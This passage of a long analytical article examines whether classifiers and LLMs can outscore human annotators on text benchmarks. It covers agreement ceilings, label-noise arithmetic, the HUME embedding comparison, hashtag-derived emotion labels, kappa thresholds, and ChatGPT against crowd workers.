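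Ranaldi and colleagues also asked four people to label 12 short texts as legal or illegal. The annotators barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.12). One agreed fairly well with the gold labels (0.67), but the other three did not (0.38, 0.17 and 0.17). Over three runs, the BERT that had read all the texts made two mistakes on the same 12. Twelve texts are too few to measure the gap, but they illustrate the task. The gold label for "All times are UTC" was "illegal", and the gold label for "Do you have a coupon code?" was "legal".

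Nothing in those sentences is legal or illegal, so an annotator who judged the sentence itself had almost no basis for choosing a label. The gold labels come from tagged links to web pages, and each text apparently takes the label of its page. BERT could learn which phrases and layouts appeared on the pages tagged as illegal, even when they had no connection to crime.

Other results support this explanation. A classifier that used only how often each part of speech occurred, not the words themselves, scored 83.7% on the drug pages, almost the same as the fine-tuned BERT. Another that used only features such as word length, capital letters and punctuation scored 81.3%. Both classifiers and BERT scored near chance when moved from drug pages to forums. The researchers split the texts at random, so text from the same site could end up in both the training and test sets, and a model could learn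 to recognise the site.

Drug advertisements and forum discussions differ in many ways, so the drop on forums doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about illegality. Even BERT models trained on forums reached only 65% to 72% there. But if BERT had learned general signs of illegal trade, some of that should have carried over, and a score of 50.7% on a two-way choice suggests that almost none did. It would be better to put all of a site's pages in either the training set or the test set, so that a model could no longer score well by recognising the site.

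## Can a model be more accurate than the people who made the labels?

When gold labels come from a record, the annotators' skill doesn't limit the model's accuracy. On CZE-NEC's source task, the four annotators hardly agreed with each other, yet the model named the right site for 80 of the 100 articles. It is less obvious that a model can outperform people on judgment labels such as sentiment, because it learns from people's labels and is scored on how well it matches them.

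### The agreement ceiling

Many researchers have treated it as a rule that if two annotators give the same label to 70% of texts, no model can match the annotators on more than about 70%. This limit is called the agreement ceiling. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, Boguslav and Cohen (2017) quote six papers that state the rule, including one that calls average agreement figures "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the six cites evidence for it. Boguslav and Cohen and a professional literature search service both looked for a source that established the rule, and neither found one.

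They then looked for counterexamples. The search service examined about 100 papers that mention both annotator agreement and a system's score, and found 20 systems in six papers that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting heart attacks from health records, and spotting lies in recordings of trials. For these 20 systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

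The search left out papers in which the systems did worse than the annotators' agreement, so the 20 systems show that a model can exceed that agreement but not how often it happens. The comparison also mixes metrics, because researchers typically measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance, and systems with F1, which does not. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long document. With two equally common labels, annotators who agree on 68% of texts have an F1 of 0.68 but a kappa of only 0.36.

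### Simulated annotators

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by simulating the annotators and using the same metric throughout. Each simulated text was a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. An annotator labelled it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x), which is 50% when x is 0 and 73% when x is 1.

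Two annotators who followed this rule each labelled all 100 test texts and half of the 1,000 training texts. Richie and colleagues then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on the training labels, and repeated the whole process 100 times. The annotators' average F1 against each other was 0.58, while the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67. The corresponding kappa values were 0.16 and 0.35.

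The model matches annotators more often than they match each other because it always chooses the likelier label. Suppose two annotators would each independently call a certain text positive 70% of the time. Both say "positive" with probability 0.49 and both say "negative" with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A model that always says "positive" matches each of them 70% of the time. In general, if the likelier label has probability p, the model's advantage on that text is (2p − 1)(1 − p). This is zero when the annotators are certain or evenly split, and greater than zero in between.

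The two annotators follow the same rule, so they could be one person labelling the texts twice. How consistently a person labels the same texts therefore does not set an upper limit on a model's accuracy either.

Richie and colleagues then changed four conditions to make the simulation more realistic:

| Condition | What they varied | Effect on the model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator bias | One annotator says "positive" more readily than the other | Grows with the bias |
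| Annotator consistency | How reliably annotators pick the label they find likelier | The model can still lead when kappa is 0.6 or 0.7 |
| Missing information | Annotators use a second feature that the model cannot see | Shrinks, and sometimes disappears |
| Randomness in the model | The model sometimes picks the less likely label, as people do | Shrinks, and sometimes disappears |

Richie and colleagues ran all 54 combinations 400 times each, and the model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of them. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of them it also chose labels partly at random. The model also beat the annotators' agreement in the combination they consider realistic, where the annotators are slightly biased and have a kappa of 0.61, and the model lacks a little information.

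When two annotators have different biases, a model trained on both their labels learns a threshold between theirs, so it agrees with each of them more than they agree with each other. But this compromise isn't necessarily closer to the truth. These simulated texts have no correct labels, so the experiments refute the agreement ceiling but don't show that a model can be more accurate than people.

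### What a score means when some gold labels are wrong

Suppose each text has one correct label, which is one of K classes. The model's true accuracy, a, is the share of texts it labels correctly, and g is the share for which the gold labels are correct. Suppose also that the model's errors are independent of the errors in the gold labels, and that both are spread evenly over the wrong classes.

The model can match the gold label in two ways. Both can be right, which happens with probability ag. Or both can be wrong, with probability (1 − a)(1 − g), and happen to land on the same one of the K − 1 wrong labels. The model's expected score is therefore:

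ag + (1 − a)(1 − g) / (K − 1)

Suppose a task has two classes, and its annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. If the gold label is the majority vote of five annotators, it is right 94.2% of the time. A new annotator's expected score against the gold label is 0.80 × 0.942 + 0.20 × 0.058, or 76.5%. The expected score of a model with a true accuracy of 95% is 0.95 × 0.942 + 0.05 × 0.058, or 89.8%.

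| Who labels the test texts | True accuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| One new annotator | 80% | 76.5% |
| Majority vote of five new annotators | 94.2% | 89.1% |
| Model | 95% | 89.8% |
| Majority vote of seven new annotators | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| Perfect reader | 100% | 94.2% |

Any two annotators agree on 68% of the texts (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2), so the model scores almost 22 points above the supposed ceiling. It beats every individual by a wide margin, but the group of five by only 0.7 points. Confirming that smaller lead would take well over 10,000 test texts. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) calls the number of people needed to match a classifier its rater equivalence. Here it is between five and seven.

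In this example, even a perfect reader scores only 94.2%, because the accuracy of the gold labels limits the score, not the agreement between annotators.

Errors of this kind also do not change the ranking of models. As long as the gold labels are better than guesses, the score rises steadily with true accuracy, although the gaps shrink. The model's true lead of 15 points over one annotator appears as 13.3. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) reports a related theorem for label errors that depend only on a text's true class.

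In practice, nobody knows a or g. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that the average annotator's true accuracy can still be bounded. It is at most the square root of the average agreement between pairs of annotators, provided that one annotator being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. In the example, the average agreement is 0.68, so the upper bound is 82.5%, slightly above the actual 80%.

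They also showed that the model's true accuracy is at least its score against the gold labels if, on texts where the gold label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one. Since 89.8% is higher than 82.5%, a researcher who accepted both assumptions could conclude that the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

Xu, Walder and Xu applied this method to published results. On a two-class sentiment task, they estimated that the average annotator was right at most 93.9% of the time, while the best model scored 97.1%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 87.9% and 91.9%. They were 62% confident that the model was more accurate than the average annotator on sentiment, and over 99.9% confident on the second task, which has a much larger test set. On a five-class version of the sentiment task, the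 best model scored 59.1%, below the annotators' upper limit of 66.0%, so the method couldn't show which was more accurate.

Those confidence figures account only for the limited number of test texts and annotators' labels, not for the chance that the assumptions are wrong. The researchers checked the assumptions on two tasks with known correct answers. Each task had 100 images, and people had to name the most common colour or shape.

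### How a model learns a better rule than the annotators applied

A model trained on labels that are only 80% correct can reach a true accuracy of 95%, because it learns from many similar texts at once. Suppose 25 training articles are so alike that they should all get the same label, and a different annotator labels each one. If the annotators are right 80% of the time and make random mistakes, the most common label is correct more than 99.9% of the time. A model that learns that label for this sort of article will make fewer mistakes than any of the annotators.

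Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that neural networks for images tended to give a new image the most common label among similar training images.

A model can be more accurate than its training labels even when most of them are wrong. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits after deliberately changing some of the training labels. The network misread 1.01% of the test digits when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% wrong, the correct digit was the most common label for its images, at 20%, because the errors were spread over the nine other digits at about 9% each.

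Experiments with text give similar results. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT to sort news into four topics and found that it lost only about 10 points of accuracy when 70% of the training labels were randomly wrong. BERT learned the general pattern first, but with enough training it also memorised the wrong labels, and its accuracy fell sharply. Zhu and colleagues could stop training before this happened by tracking BERT's score on a validation set, even one with the same share of wrong labels.

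Random label errors can reduce a model's accuracy, particularly when the training set is small. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a transformer on 2,818 short messages and tested it on 1,065 others. They detected no loss of accuracy when 10% of the training labels were randomly wrong, but accuracy fell by 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. Each figure comes from a single run, and an LLM wrote both the messages and their labels.

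### When the errors follow a pattern

Averaging only removes mistakes that are unrelated to what the text or image contains. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator sorting pictures of cats and dogs who labels every poodle as a cat. The most common label for poodles is then "cat", and adding more pictures labelled by the same person doesn't help. On handwritten digits, their network reached almost 100% accuracy when 20% of the training labels were wrong at random, but only about 80% when the same number of errors was concentrated in groups of similar images.

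Text classifiers are vulnerable in the same way. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the label most easily confused with the right one, the model lost 7.4 points instead of 3.4. Zhu and colleagues tested BERT on Hausa news topics with labels from keyword rules, such as labelling a text "Africa" if it mentioned an African country or capital. About half the labels were wrong, and BERT's accuracy was up to 35 points lower than with correct labels. The Hausa training set had only 2,045 texts, compared with 108,000 for the four news topics, so its size may account for some of the difference.

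In all these experiments the test labels were correct, so the damage from errors in the training labels was visible. In a benchmark, the same people often label both the training and test sets, so a model that learns their systematic errors is scored as correct when it repeats them.

Suppose the people who labelled a set of tweets as hateful or harmless counted friendly swearing as hateful, making the gold label wrong for 10% of the tweets. A perfect reader who doesn't know about this convention scores 90%. A model that has learned the convention scores 98%, matching the gold label equally often on the correctly and incorrectly labelled tweets. Its true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 88%. The model scores 8 points higher than the reader on the benchmark but is about 12 points less accurate.

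Xu, Walder and Xu's method would fail here because it would treat 98% as a lower bound on the model's true accuracy. Their assumption about the model's errors is false in this case because the model repeats the wrong label on 98% of the tweets whose gold labels are wrong.

Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated annotators who made random errors and annotators who overused one of five labels. They trained a neural network on 2,000 examples labeled with these errors, then scored it on another 1,000 twice, once against labels with the same kind of errors and once against the true labels. When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the true labels. When the annotators overused one label, the score against their labels was often too high. If the link between the input and the true label was weak, this could happen even when the annotators'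 kappa was above 0.8, a level researchers often take as a guarantee of good data.

Classifiers with very different true accuracies can get the same score. Resnick and colleagues describe a two-class task on which 90% of the gold labels are correct. A classifier that is always right scores 90%, but so does one that is right on only 80% of the texts, if it repeats every wrong gold label and is also wrong on another 10% of all texts, where the gold label is correct. If the errors were known to be independent, a researcher could find the true accuracy by solving the formula above for a. Resnick and colleagues warn that independence is generally not a safe assumption, because classifiers may rely on different features from people or process them differently.

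### Evidence that can separate the two cases

In both worked examples, the model outscores the person it is compared with. The most informative texts to check are those where the model agrees with the gold label but the person does not.

| | Random errors | Wrong convention |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 76.5% | 90% |
| Model's score | 89.8% | 98% |
| Person's true accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Model's true accuracy | 95% | 88.4% |
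| Texts where the model and gold label agree against the person | 18.1% | 9.8% |
| Share of those texts where the gold label is right | 98.7% | 0% |

Experts could easily tell the two cases apart by relabelling a few dozen of these texts without seeing the earlier labels. Their labels would nearly always match the gold label in the first case and the person's label in the second. Real benchmarks probably have both kinds of error, so the result would usually fall in between. The experts need to work from the meaning of the labels instead of the original guidelines, which might lead them to repeat the convention they are supposed to check.

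Relabelling only the texts where the model and the gold label differ is less useful for this purpose. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used this method on 640 texts from four datasets that test factual consistency. Two of the researchers relabelled every text where a group of LLMs disagreed with the original label, without seeing either label. They found errors in 6% to 21% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. When the LLMs disagreed with more than 95% confidence, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

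However, Nahum and colleagues kept the original label whenever the LLMs agreed with it, so they could not find errors that the LLMs and the original labels shared. In the swearing example, the model and the gold label differ on only 2% of the tweets. Relabelling those tweets would correct 0.2% of the gold labels and leave 9.8% wrong.

It also helps to estimate how accurate the gold labels are. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the phone has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right. A score well above that would mean the model was matching the labellers' errors, but the best model reached only 86.13%. The estimate is rough because it depends on one person who listened to 197 clips and got three wrong. In the swearing example, an estimate of about 90% would show that a model scoring 98% had learned some of the errors. A model scoring at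 or below the estimate may also have learned some, as Resnick and colleagues' example shows.

A bigger test set makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the effect of the annotators' shared habits. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes this point about calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in the annotators' disagreements. A researcher takes only the texts that two annotators labelled differently and tests whether one annotator's label helps predict the other's. If it does, the disagreements aren't random. The test needs at least three classes, because with two classes one label always determines the other on these texts. It also can't detect a convention that every annotator follows, since a shared convention doesn't cause disagreements.

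## Does a low human score mean the labels are bad?

El Assadi and colleagues argue that a low human score often means the labels are bad. They compared people with embedding models and found that the models' lead was largest where annotators agreed least. They concluded that the models were reproducing patterns in the labels, not understanding the texts better, and they recommend repairing or removing such datasets. But people can also score badly when the labels are right, as with CZE-NEC's source labels, which record the site that published each article.

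### People against embedding models

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. In a project called HUME, El Assadi and colleagues compared people with 13 of these models, which had between 23 million and 7 billion parameters. They used 16 datasets from MTEB, the standard collection of tests for embedding models. Four are classification tasks, and the rest involve grouping texts by topic, ranking search results or rating how similar two sentences are. Some cover several languages, which makes 26 comparisons. People averaged 77.6, and three models scored higher, with the best averaging 80.1.

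Two annotators labelled each English task. The table shows accuracy on the classification tasks, with 95% intervals for people.

| Task | Texts | Kappa | People | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, English | 48 | 0.39 | 45.8 (32.6 to 59.7) | 75.4 |
| Tweet sentiment, English | 45 | 0.41 | 84.4 (71.2 to 92.3) | 90.9 |
| Toxic comments, English | 45 | 0.55 | 73.3 (59.0 to 84.0) | 86.7 |
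| Sentiment, English | 40 | 0.24 | 77.5 (62.5 to 87.7) | 95.5 |
| Sentiment, Arabic | 40 | one annotator | 95.0 (83.5 to 98.6) | 77.5 |
| Sentiment, Norwegian | 40 | one annotator | 85.0 (70.9 to 92.9) | 75.0 |
| Sentiment, Russian | 40 | one annotator | 92.5 (80.1 to 97.4) | 81.2 |

On the four English datasets, people averaged 70.3 and the best model averaged 87.1. The paper's main text also gives 87.1 as the best model's score on emotion, but the score in its detailed results is 75.4, so the model's lead on emotion is about 30 points, not 41.

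People scored higher than every model on Arabic, Norwegian and Russian sentiment. El Assadi and colleagues suggest that native speakers have cultural knowledge the models lack. Only the Arabic result is clear, because the best models' scores in Norwegian and Russian fall inside the human intervals. Each result also depends on one person. Newer models have come out since the comparison. HUME tested the first EmbeddingGemma, while CodeSOTA's *Embeddings* (2026) lists EmbeddingGemma 2, whose model card Google updated in October 2026.

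The human scores on the English tasks are not averages of the two annotators' scores. On tweet sentiment, the two chose the same label for 28 of the 45 texts. On the other 17, at most one of them could have matched the gold label, so their average accuracy cannot exceed (28 + 17/2) / 45, or 81.1%. The published score is 84.4%, so it must be either one annotator's score or the score of their combined answers. Combining their answers requires a rule for breaking ties on more than a third of these texts.

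### Are the models copying label patterns?

El Assadi and colleagues reason that annotators who disagree have no common rule for choosing a label. A classifier trained on the dataset can still learn the labellers' habits, so a higher score doesn't show that it understands the text better. The researchers call human consensus a "validity threshold" and treat a model score far above the human score on a low-agreement task as a warning about the benchmark.

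However, the link between low agreement and a large model lead is partly arithmetic. When two annotators disagree about a text, at least one of them is wrong according to the gold label. If they agree on a share A of the texts, their average accuracy is at most (1 + A) / 2. On emotion they agreed on 25 of 48 texts, which limits the average to 76%. Careless annotators would lower both agreement and accuracy, and so widen the model's lead, even if every gold label were correct. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the annotators or the labels are at fault.

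Annotator agreement is only loosely related to how far models outperform people. Among the English classification tasks, people agreed most on toxic comments, yet the model led by 13 points on that task and by only 6 on tweet sentiment, where people agreed less. In one of the search-ranking tasks, the annotators' rankings correlated at 0.80, and the best model still led by more than 13 points. The relationship is clearest in the grouping tasks. People nearly matched the best model at grouping texts about cities, where they agreed closely, and trailed it by 35 points at grouping scientific papers, where they agreed no more than expected by chance.

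The models also had the help of a classifier trained on gold labels, which the annotators did not. For a classification task, *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) turns the training and test texts into vectors, trains a logistic regression on the training vectors and their gold labels, and scores that classifier on the test set. An embedding model's classification score is therefore the score of a small classifier trained on its vectors.

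*The Scandinavian Embedding Benchmarks* (2024), which shares two authors with HUME and follows a similar procedure, draws 16 labelled examples per class, trains a classifier on them, repeats this ten times and averages the results. HUME's emotion scores are consistent with ten repeats, because 75.4% matches 362 correct answers out of 480 but no whole number out of 48, and the other twelve models' scores are also multiples of 1/480. If HUME also used 16 examples for each of the six emotions, each classifier saw 96 labelled texts, whereas the annotators worked from instructions and never saw a gold label.

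*Improving text classification*, a Bank of England paper, trained a similar classifier on the vectors of a small language model and found that it could match or beat GPT-4 at sentiment analysis and other classification tasks. On most datasets it needed only 60 to 75 labelled texts per class.

Systems that get the annotators' instructions but no labelled examples can test the copying explanation. If a model's lead comes from learning the gold labels, these systems shouldn't have it. El Assadi and colleagues prompted nine LLMs this way. They scored 29.2 to 43.1 on emotion, below people, but 93.0 to 100 on English sentiment, far above people. So the embedding models' advantage on emotion probably came from labelled examples, as the copying explanation predicts. On English sentiment, the labels must follow a rule that a system can find without seeing any of them, unless the LLMs had memorised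 the dataset in pretraining. The low kappa of 0.24 on that task is better evidence against the annotators than against the labels.

Even on emotion, the median embedding model scored 44.0, slightly below the human 45.8. Only two of the 13 models, Jasper and Stella, scored above the human interval, with 75.4 and 71.9, and they come from the same research project. If 96 examples were enough to reveal the pattern in the labels, more models should have learned it. The two may have been trained on this dataset or a similar one. That would be a different kind of copying, and it's hard to check because, as El Assadi and colleagues note, developers often don't publish details of their training data.

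### Where the emotion labels came from

The labels in the emotion dataset came from hashtags, according to *CARER* (Saravia, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the paper El Assadi and colleagues cite for the dataset. El Assadi and colleagues attribute the model's lead on emotion to "arbitrary majority label patterns", which suggests instead that annotators voted on each text. Saravia and colleagues collected English tweets using 339 hashtags and took each tweet's emotion from its hashtag. Tweets with #depressed or #grief counted as sadness, #mad and #pissed as anger, and #strange and #surprise as surprise. They called these "noisy labels" and replaced the hashtags with a placeholder before training so that a model could not use them to predict the label.

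Saravia and colleagues list eight emotions, none of which is love, while the version in HUME has six, including love. The six-label version was probably also collected using hashtags. If so, its labels come from metadata, and a reader who sees only the sentence has to guess which hashtag the writer used.

Some of the labels are hard to defend as readings of the sentence:

| Text (shortened) | Gold label |
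|---|---|
| "i didnt feel humiliated" | Sadness |
| Someone feels nostalgic about a fireplace | Love |
| "i feel shame in a strange way" | Surprise |
| Someone feels cheated because a partner spends hours a day gaming | Joy |

The first two come from *emotion*, a copy of the six-label data on the Hugging Face website, and the other two from El Assadi and colleagues. In the first three, a single word seems to have determined the label. "Humiliated" goes with sadness even though the writer denies feeling it, and "strange" goes with surprise, as the hashtag #strange did. A classifier can learn such associations from a few examples. A person who understands the word "didnt" will choose another label and be marked wrong. No keyword explains why feeling cheated is labeled joy, so that label is probably just wrong.

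A handful of texts can't show how common either problem is. But the texts and the origin of the labels are better evidence for the conclusion about this dataset than kappa is. They also suggest that the labels follow a convention that ties words to emotions, which is a more specific fault than being arbitrary.

### The proposed kappa threshold

El Assadi and colleagues recommend improving or removing any dataset on which annotators' kappa is below 0.4. For tasks with scores instead of labels, the cut-off is a correlation of 0.6. Their own samples are too small to apply these cut-offs reliably.

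The uncertainty of a kappa can be approximated from the raw agreement A, the chance agreement C and the number of texts n:

standard error ≈ √(A(1 − A)/n) / (1 − C)

On emotion, the observed agreement (A) is 0.521 on 48 examples (n), and a kappa of 0.39 implies a chance agreement (C) of about 0.214. The standard error of kappa is then 0.072 / 0.786, or 0.092, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.57.

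| Task | Kappa | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.39 | 0.21 to 0.57 |
| Tweet sentiment | 0.41 | 0.19 to 0.63 |
| Toxic comments | 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Sentiment, English | 0.24 | −0.06 to 0.54 |

All four intervals contain 0.4, so none of these datasets clearly passes or fails. If the annotators had agreed on one more emotion text, kappa would have been about 0.42 and the dataset would have passed. Measuring kappa to within 0.05 on a task like this would take about 620 texts. Even then, the result would describe only these two annotators, who had no special training for the tasks.

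El Assadi and colleagues don't apply the rule consistently. They list three datasets for replacement: emotion, the grouping of scientific papers, and a Russian set of sentence pairs rated for similarity. English sentiment has a lower kappa than emotion but isn't on the list. One English similarity dataset has a correlation of 0.58, just under the cut-off, yet they include it among their examples of reliable tasks.

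The Russian similarity set had only one annotator, so nobody could have measured agreement on it, but reading the pairs revealed problems. Some were rated identical in meaning although one sentence contained much more information than the other, and others included page numbers and advertisements left over from web pages. These problems are much stronger evidence of bad labels than a low kappa would have been.

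Labels can be bad even when the human score is high. On Russian sentiment, the annotator matched 37 of 40 labels, yet El Assadi and colleagues report that many of the texts are neutral press releases that do not fit "positive" or "negative". One gives a pension fund's total savings. An annotator can match such labels by guessing the labeling convention, for example that news of a large sum counts as positive.

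The threshold gives odd results when the labels come from existing records. On CZE-NEC, it would remove the source, author gender and weekday tasks, where kappa was 0.20 or lower, and keep category. But the publisher and date are facts about each article, while category is the task whose labels Kydlíček and Libovický call disputable.

It might still make sense to leave the source task out of a benchmark meant to measure understanding, because naming a publisher requires knowledge of house styles more than comprehension. This reason doesn't depend on how accurate the labels are.

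El Assadi and colleagues also propose that leaderboards show human agreement beside model scores, which avoids a cut-off. They note that a model score of 85% would be 185% of the human score on emotion, but 97% of it on ranking search results. Showing human agreement is useful to readers, but these percentages of the human score look more exact than they are. The interval for the human score on emotion is 32.6 to 59.7, so 85% could be anywhere from 142% to 261% of human performance.

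### How many labels are wrong?

People can check the labels directly. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, did this for GoEmotions, a Google dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 27 emotions. Its workers judged whether the original emotion was reasonably accurate for 1,000 random comments and found strong errors in 308.

Sampling error is small, at about three points either way, but the judgements behind the figure are less certain. The workers apparently saw the original label and decided whether to accept it, which is easier than choosing one of 27 emotions and probably makes people more lenient. On the other hand, the company benefits if other people's labels look bad. Its examples include an obscene shout of excitement that the dataset labels as a negative emotion, which few readers would defend. Many other comments could reasonably be labelled annoyance or disapproval,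 and reviewers who count such cases as errors will get a much higher error rate than those who don't.

The label error rate also varies a lot between datasets. Nahum and colleagues relabelled factual consistency data and estimated a rate of 6% to 21%. A rate of 30% in one emotion dataset is therefore weak evidence of the rate in news topic or spam datasets.

Benchmark maintainers also find errors without publishing an error rate. MTEB's *Classification* page lists 472 tasks and includes many datasets in a second version that "corrects errors found in the original data", such as Arabic and Danish tweets, scientific papers and customers' questions to a bank. Not all of these corrections concern labels. The corrected version of one Bengali sentiment dataset has 10,092 comments instead of 11,807, so at least some texts were removed. The page also shows whether people annotated each dataset or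 its creators derived the labels from other data. This is the first thing to check when a human score seems low.

Wrong test labels do the most damage when some models reproduce them more than others. In *Bad Labels*, koaning quotes a study that corrected the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The study found that the smaller of two networks overtook the larger one if the share of originally mislabelled test images rose by just 6%. Random errors would have affected both networks alike, so the larger one had probably learned more of them. El Assadi and colleagues suspect the same mechanism in text, but this result comes from images and compares two models, not a model and a person.

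### When disagreement is legitimate

Checking labels for errors assumes that each text has one right answer. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* contrasts judging emotion with guessing the weight of an ox. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that hundreds of people at a livestock competition had guessed an ox's weight, and that their average of 1,197 pounds was one pound off. A scale could settle that question. But if one person thinks a comment expresses gratitude and two others think it expresses approval, no similar measurement shows that the first is wrong.

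El Assadi and colleagues partly accept this. They write that some disagreement is natural variation in judgement rather than a flaw in the dataset, and cite Barbara Plank's 2022 paper, which questions whether human label variation is a problem. They suggest that future benchmarks could preserve the variation instead of reducing it to a single gold label. This fits badly with their kappa threshold, because datasets with a lot of natural variation would be among the first it excluded.

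Suppose ten people read a tweet by a shop worker who has to laugh at customers' dull jokes. Five label it sadness, three anger and two surprise. A benchmark with one gold label would record sadness and mark half of these readers wrong. Two readers drawn at random from a population with the same split would agree only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A benchmark that kept all ten answers could score a model on whether it gives sadness a probability of about 0.5, anger about 0.3 and surprise about 0.2. A model that is certain of sadness would then lose points, although it gets full marks against the single label.

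With only two annotators, natural variation in how people read a text is hard to tell from carelessness. If 90% of readers agree on a text, two random readers will disagree about it 18% of the time, and if readers are evenly split, they will disagree half the time, so a single disagreement could come from either kind of text. Ten annotators per text would usually be enough to tell the two kinds of text apart.

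Asking the same people to label the same texts again a few weeks later would also help explain why they disagree. People who repeat their own answers but differ from each other probably read the texts differently. People who contradict themselves were probably guessing or not paying attention. Disagreement that follows people's backgrounds, as when Brazilian and Portuguese readers disagreed about the football sentence, is also unlikely to come from carelessness.

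This view applies mainly to labels that depend on judgment, and less to labels such as an article's publisher, which has only one recorded answer. Emotion labels taken from hashtags fall somewhere in between, because the writer chose one tag but may have felt several emotions.

### Reading agreement and accuracy together

Neither a low score nor a low kappa is enough to judge the labels, but the combination narrows down the possible causes.

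| Pattern | Example | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement, high accuracy | Pronouns in CLUEWSC2020 (annotators scored 94, 97 and 95) | The text settles the answer and the labels follow the ordinary reading | Whether annotators and labellers share a mistaken convention |
| High agreement, low accuracy | CZE-NEC category (kappa 0.65, accuracy 60.76, macro-F1 40.26) | Readers share a reading that the site did not use, or rare classes lower macro-F1 | Accuracy beside macro-F1, scores per class, and texts where annotators agree against the gold label |
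| Low agreement, accuracy near chance | CZE-NEC source (kappa 0.08, accuracy 30.25 with six sites) | Readers can't see or don't know the evidence, though the labels may be correct | Whether the record is accurate, and whether models or experienced readers beat chance on new texts |
| Low agreement, middling accuracy | HUME emotion (kappa 0.39, accuracy 45.8 with six labels) | Several defensible answers, an unfamiliar convention, wrong labels or careless annotators | Where the labels came from, and how more annotators label the same texts without seeing the gold labels |

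Annotators with very high accuracy can hardly have low agreement. If two people each match 95% of the gold labels, they must agree with each other on at least 90% of the texts. Their kappa can still be low if one label is so common that chance agreement is also about 90%.

When annotators agree with each other more often than with the gold labels, they must sometimes choose the same answer when it differs from the gold label. On CZE-NEC's category task, a kappa of 0.65 means pairs of annotators agreed on at least 65% of the articles, because kappa is never higher than raw agreement. But the average annotator matched the site's category on only about 61%. The average pair must therefore have chosen the same "wrong" category for at least 4% of articles, and probably more.

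These are the articles to read first. Some will reflect a labeling convention. Kydlíček and Libovický write that they should have considered leaving out the Home and Foreign sections because those sections are so broad. A story about a bankrupt Czech football club, for example, could reasonably go under Home, Sport or Economy. The dataset keeps each site's original category name, so a researcher can check whether the annotators' choice was closer to it than the merged label was.

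For emotion, the two annotators chose the same label for 25 of the 48 texts, but the human score corresponds to only 22 correct answers. Any sensible way of combining their answers keeps a label they both chose, so on at least three texts they agreed on an emotion that differed from the gold label. Reading those texts would show whether the gold labels were wrong. The 23 texts on which the annotators disagreed need more readers to show whether they are ambiguous.

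The source labels may be correct. If they were mostly wrong or random, the model could not have predicted the right site for 80 of the 100 articles after training only on older ones. Researchers should still check for agency reports that several sites published with small changes, because the recorded publisher of such an article is correct even though the text fits the other sites equally well.

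## Do large language models now label text better than people?

Like an annotator, a prompted LLM has not been trained on the benchmark's gold labels, so it can usually apply a label convention only if the prompt includes it.

A prompted LLM may outscore people because it applies the instructions more consistently than hurried workers do, or because it has more subject knowledge from pretraining. It may also have memorised the test texts and their labels, or the people in the comparison may have been weak annotators.

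As of late 2026, LLMs label text better than typical crowd workers on many tasks. Results against trained annotators and experts are mixed. LLMs often do about as well as one careful person, but on some tasks they are far worse.

### ChatGPT against crowd workers in 2023

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers given the same written instructions. The 6,183 texts were tweets and news articles, mostly about how social media sites remove or flag posts (content moderation). The tasks included deciding whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered and which of 14 policy frames it used. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost.

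The gold labels came from political science students whom the researchers had trained as annotators, so ChatGPT's higher accuracy means that it matched the students' labels more often than the crowd workers did. The workers had good approval ratings on the platform, but the paper reports no practice round like the one for SuperGLUE. Two workers agreed on the label for only about 56% of the texts, compared with 79% for two trained annotators.

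Gilardi and colleagues calculated accuracy only on texts that both trained annotators had labelled the same way. This left out about a fifth of the texts, probably including many of the ambiguous ones. Both ChatGPT and the crowd workers would probably have scored lower on the full set, but the effect on the gap between them is unclear. ChatGPT's lead tended to be larger on tasks where the trained annotators agreed less, so including the missing texts may even have increased its lead.

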